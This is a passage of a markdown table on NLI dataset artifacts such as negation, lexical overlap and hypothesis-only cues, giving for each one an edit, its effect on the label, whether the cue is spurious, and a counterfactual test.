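| Negation word | delete or replace "not" | usually changes it | not spurious, but insufficient alone | keep "not", change the premise and expect the new label |
| Writer's habit of negating | rewrite for the same label without negation | none, by construction | spurious | expect the same prediction for both wordings |
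| Lexical overlap | replace a shared word | usually changes it, unless the new word is a synonym | not spurious, but insufficient alone | keep the shared words, change who does what, and also test natural high-overlap pairs |
| Other wording habits in the hypothesis | swap the phrase for one that keeps the relation | none | spurious | expect the same prediction for both wordings |
| Hypothesis alone predicts the label | none possible on a single pair | undefined | a property of the dataset, with both legitimate and spurious sources | keep the hypothesis, change the premise and expect the new label |
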